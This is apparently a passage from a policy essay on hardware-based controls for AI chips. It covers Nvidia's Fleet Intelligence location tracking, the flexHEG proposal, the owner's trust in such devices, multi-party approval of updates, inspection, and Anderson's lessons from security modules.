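Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can already do some of this. The company announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers with many chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free, open-source service that shows customers where their chips are, monitors the chips' health and checks their integrity cryptographically. It estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

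On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called the plans a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Huang was due to face questions from Congress.

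A neocloud might have installed the tool to find overheating chips, and now has to use it to show that no chips are missing. In less than a year, the location check has gone from protecting the owner to constraining the owner, with no change to the hardware. Regulators may take this as evidence that a useful product is a good way to introduce a control, but customers may become more reluctant to install the next such product.

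The tool may also reveal more than a location rule requires. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that operators already record each chip's power use and temperature, and that patterns in power use could reveal when a company is training a model. It argues that location data is harmless by comparison. But a neocloud could reasonably conclude that a tool combining location and performance data is worse than a location ping alone, especially if the neocloud doesn't know how much of that data an auditor will see.

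### The case for bundling

Combining a rule with something the owner wants can make the owner more cooperative. Haulage companies disliked limits on driving hours, but some used tachograph data to catch drivers stealing fuel. An AI developer might similarly accept an operation counter if the same device protected its model weights from theft. If its engineers found a weak spot in the enclosure's conductive mesh, they might report it, because a thief could use it too. Bundling can therefore bring back some of the help that encryptor owners give, but only with the parts that both functions share, so the developer would still have no reason to report that the counter read too low.

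Bundling does much less to prevent cheating. To continue the earlier illustration, suppose each modified chip earns its owner an extra $10,000, and protecting model weights is worth $1,000 per chip. An owner with 100,000 chips could modify 10,000 of them and keep its most valuable models on the rest. It would gain $100 million and give up protection worth $10 million. Bundling might persuade this owner to accept the device, but the enclosure would have to be almost as strong as it would without bundling.

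The owner must also have no other way to get the same benefit. Clipper's buyers could get encryption without a government key, and a chip company could sell protection for model weights without an operation counter. But a regulator can offer permission to buy, which its competitors can't. Since November 2026, American rules have required a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with an office in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. For them, the tool would only reduce a burden that the government had just created, but that could still be a strong incentive for as long as they need more American chips.

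Dalrymple (2025), who originated flexHEG, gives the most careful version of the argument in *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements such a device should meet. The talk divides security into three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read the owner's data, integrity means that nobody can alter it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop the owner from computing. The owner should be able to trust the device to preserve confidentiality and integrity, whatever updates it receives later. The governing authority should be able to restrict availability, even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner to resist. The owner should also know that the device will stop a computation only under disclosed rules.

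This avoids Clipper's central mistake, because the authority controls what the chip may run but gets no key to the owner's data. In practice, that control is harder to separate from access to the data. Dalrymple suggests that the device could require safety tests when a developer trains on biological sequences, or have another AI system attack a model before releasing its weights. The device would have to examine the data and the model to do this. It could do so inside the enclosure, but an outsider who learned that it had required the biological tests would learn something about the training data. Dalrymple would also allow some rules to contain confidential test material, so the owner couldn't read everything that governs its chips.

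### Where owner and rule-setter disagree

Control of updates is the hardest issue to settle in advance. Dalrymple wants authorities to be able to change the rules about every ten minutes so they can respond to an AI emergency. The owner's engineers couldn't study each update before it took effect, and letting them refuse updates would defeat the purpose of the emergency power. Dalrymple would let an update permanently prohibit certain kinds of future rules, so the authorities could promise, for example, that no update will ever send out the owner's data. But someone would have to define "the owner's data" precisely enough for a processor to enforce the promise, and any loophole in the definition would also be permanent.

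The guarantee processors would hold the keys to encrypted traffic between chips, so the owner has to trust that no copies leave the enclosure. Tamper-resistant hardware can also protect an owner from its own government. Anderson (2001), in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, was concerned about a British bill that would let officials demand decryption keys from a company's staff and forbid them to tell their employer. He suggested hardware that could guarantee the destruction of a key on a fixed date, whatever the staff did. A chip owner might want its logs destroyed in the same way, but an inspector who hopes to compare months of logs with electricity bills would want the device to keep them.

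Disputes over false alarms are mainly about money. An honest owner might spend a day with inspectors because of a late ping, or lose a $30,000 chip because of a faulty sensor in a tamper-responsive enclosure. The regulator pays for neither unless the law requires it to, so it can set the alarms to be very sensitive. If it had to compensate owners for every chip destroyed by mistake, it would be more careful, but it would also have to work out which chips were destroyed by accident and which were destroyed while someone was practising opening them.

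The Chinese regulator's complaint about remote shutdown would be accurate for an imported chip that needed regular licences from an American authority. The US government could promise to use remote shutdown only against smugglers, but a buyer planning for a future crisis between the two countries would give that promise little weight.

A design that reduces the owner's fear of surveillance can increase its fear of shutdown. Dalrymple describes a location check that sends nothing out. Satellites broadcast signed signals, an antenna passes them through a data diode, and the device calculates its location. (An owner could put the antenna in Malaysia and forward the signals to China, but a device with an accurate clock might detect the delay.) This check is much more private than a ping, but nobody outside learns that the chip has moved, so the rule has no effect unless the device itself can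 disable the chip. A ping reveals where the chip is but can leave it running. An owner can avoid both the ping and the shutdown mechanism only if the regulator relies on something outside the chip, such as visits by inspectors.

### What the remedies leave unsettled

Designers have four main ways to reassure the owner, and each works on a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it offers the owner | What it leaves unsettled |
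|---|---|---|
| Open designs | A chance to look for hidden functions | Whether the delivered chip matches the design |
| Random inspection of units | Evidence about the delivered chips | Functions that arrive later in an update |
| Several parties approving updates | No single government can change the rules | Who gets a vote, and what happens in a deadlock |
| Narrow outputs | A limit on what outsiders can learn | False alarms and shutdown |

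Publishing the design would have answered one of the complaints about Clipper. Dalrymple thinks designers could go further and prove mathematically that the device's software has no exploitable bugs. He cites HACMS, an American military research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that this is possible. The owner and the regulator could each check such a proof on their own computers, without relying on the manufacturer or a foreign auditor, which makes it one of the few measures that reassure both sides. But a proof covers only the properties someone has written down, and Dalrymple is less certain that engineers can secure the hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

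Inspecting random chips works better against a hidden off-switch than a hidden leak. A buyer of 10,000 chips could take apart ten for about $300,000. If every chip had an off-switch, all ten would contain it. If only 100 had one, the chance of finding any would be under 10%, but losing 100 chips would do little damage. A leak is more dangerous because one rigged chip could expose the keys it shares with its partners. The right to take chips apart also gives a dishonest owner samples to practise tampering with. A laboratory that both sides trust could do the inspections instead, though arms inspectors and their hosts have had trouble agreeing even on equipment.

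When several parties approve updates, the voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose seven parties hold keys and any five can approve a new restriction. Any three can then block it, which protects the owner. But if renewing a licence also takes five signatures, any three parties can stop the chips by refusing to sign. An owner would therefore want new restrictions to need many signatures and renewals to need few. If a renewal needed only two signatures, the chips would keep running unless six of the seven parties refused. A regulator worried about an emergency would want restrictions to need few signatures and renewals to need many. Requiring more signatures also makes delays more likely. If each party independently has a 90% chance of responding within an hour, at least five of the seven will do so about 97% of the time, but all seven will do so only 48% of the time.

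A narrow output, such as a statement that a chip is within 80 kilometres of a certain server, limits what a ping can reveal. The commands that a device accepts need similar limits. Anderson had designed a security module for banks, and one bank was giving its customers longer account numbers without changing their PINs, so it asked for a command that took an old account number, a new one and a PIN, and returned the difference between the old and new PINs. Anderson supplied the command and told the bank to remove it after the job, but the bank left it in place. About eighteen months later, one of the bank's programmers realised, and told his boss, that he could work out the managing director's PIN by entering his own account number and PIN with the director's account number. If his PIN was 7654 and the module returned 1234, the director's PIN was 6420.

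Each output of that command looked harmless, and the bank had a good reason to want it. A device that protects weights, counts operations, checks locations and runs safety tests would need many more commands. Anderson mentions an IBM module with more than 100, and asks how anyone could be sure that no chain of 17 of them would reveal a key. With 100 commands there are 10³⁴ such chains, before counting the possible inputs. Adding benefits to a device may therefore make it more attractive to owners but harder for them to trust. A developer that wants protection for its weights might do better with two small devices than one large one, although it could then more easily keep the protection while attacking the counter, much as Blaze kept Clipper's encryption while defeating its key escrow.

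These remedies leave open who pays for a mistake and who may stop the chips. Within one country, compensation and a right of appeal could resolve much of this, because the owner can take the regulator to court. They would do little for a Chinese company that had to rely on an American licence. To reassure that company, the United States would have to give China enough votes to block a shutdown. Two states that had agreed to cap their own training runs might accept that arrangement, but it would make an export control depend on the consent of the country it was meant to restrict.
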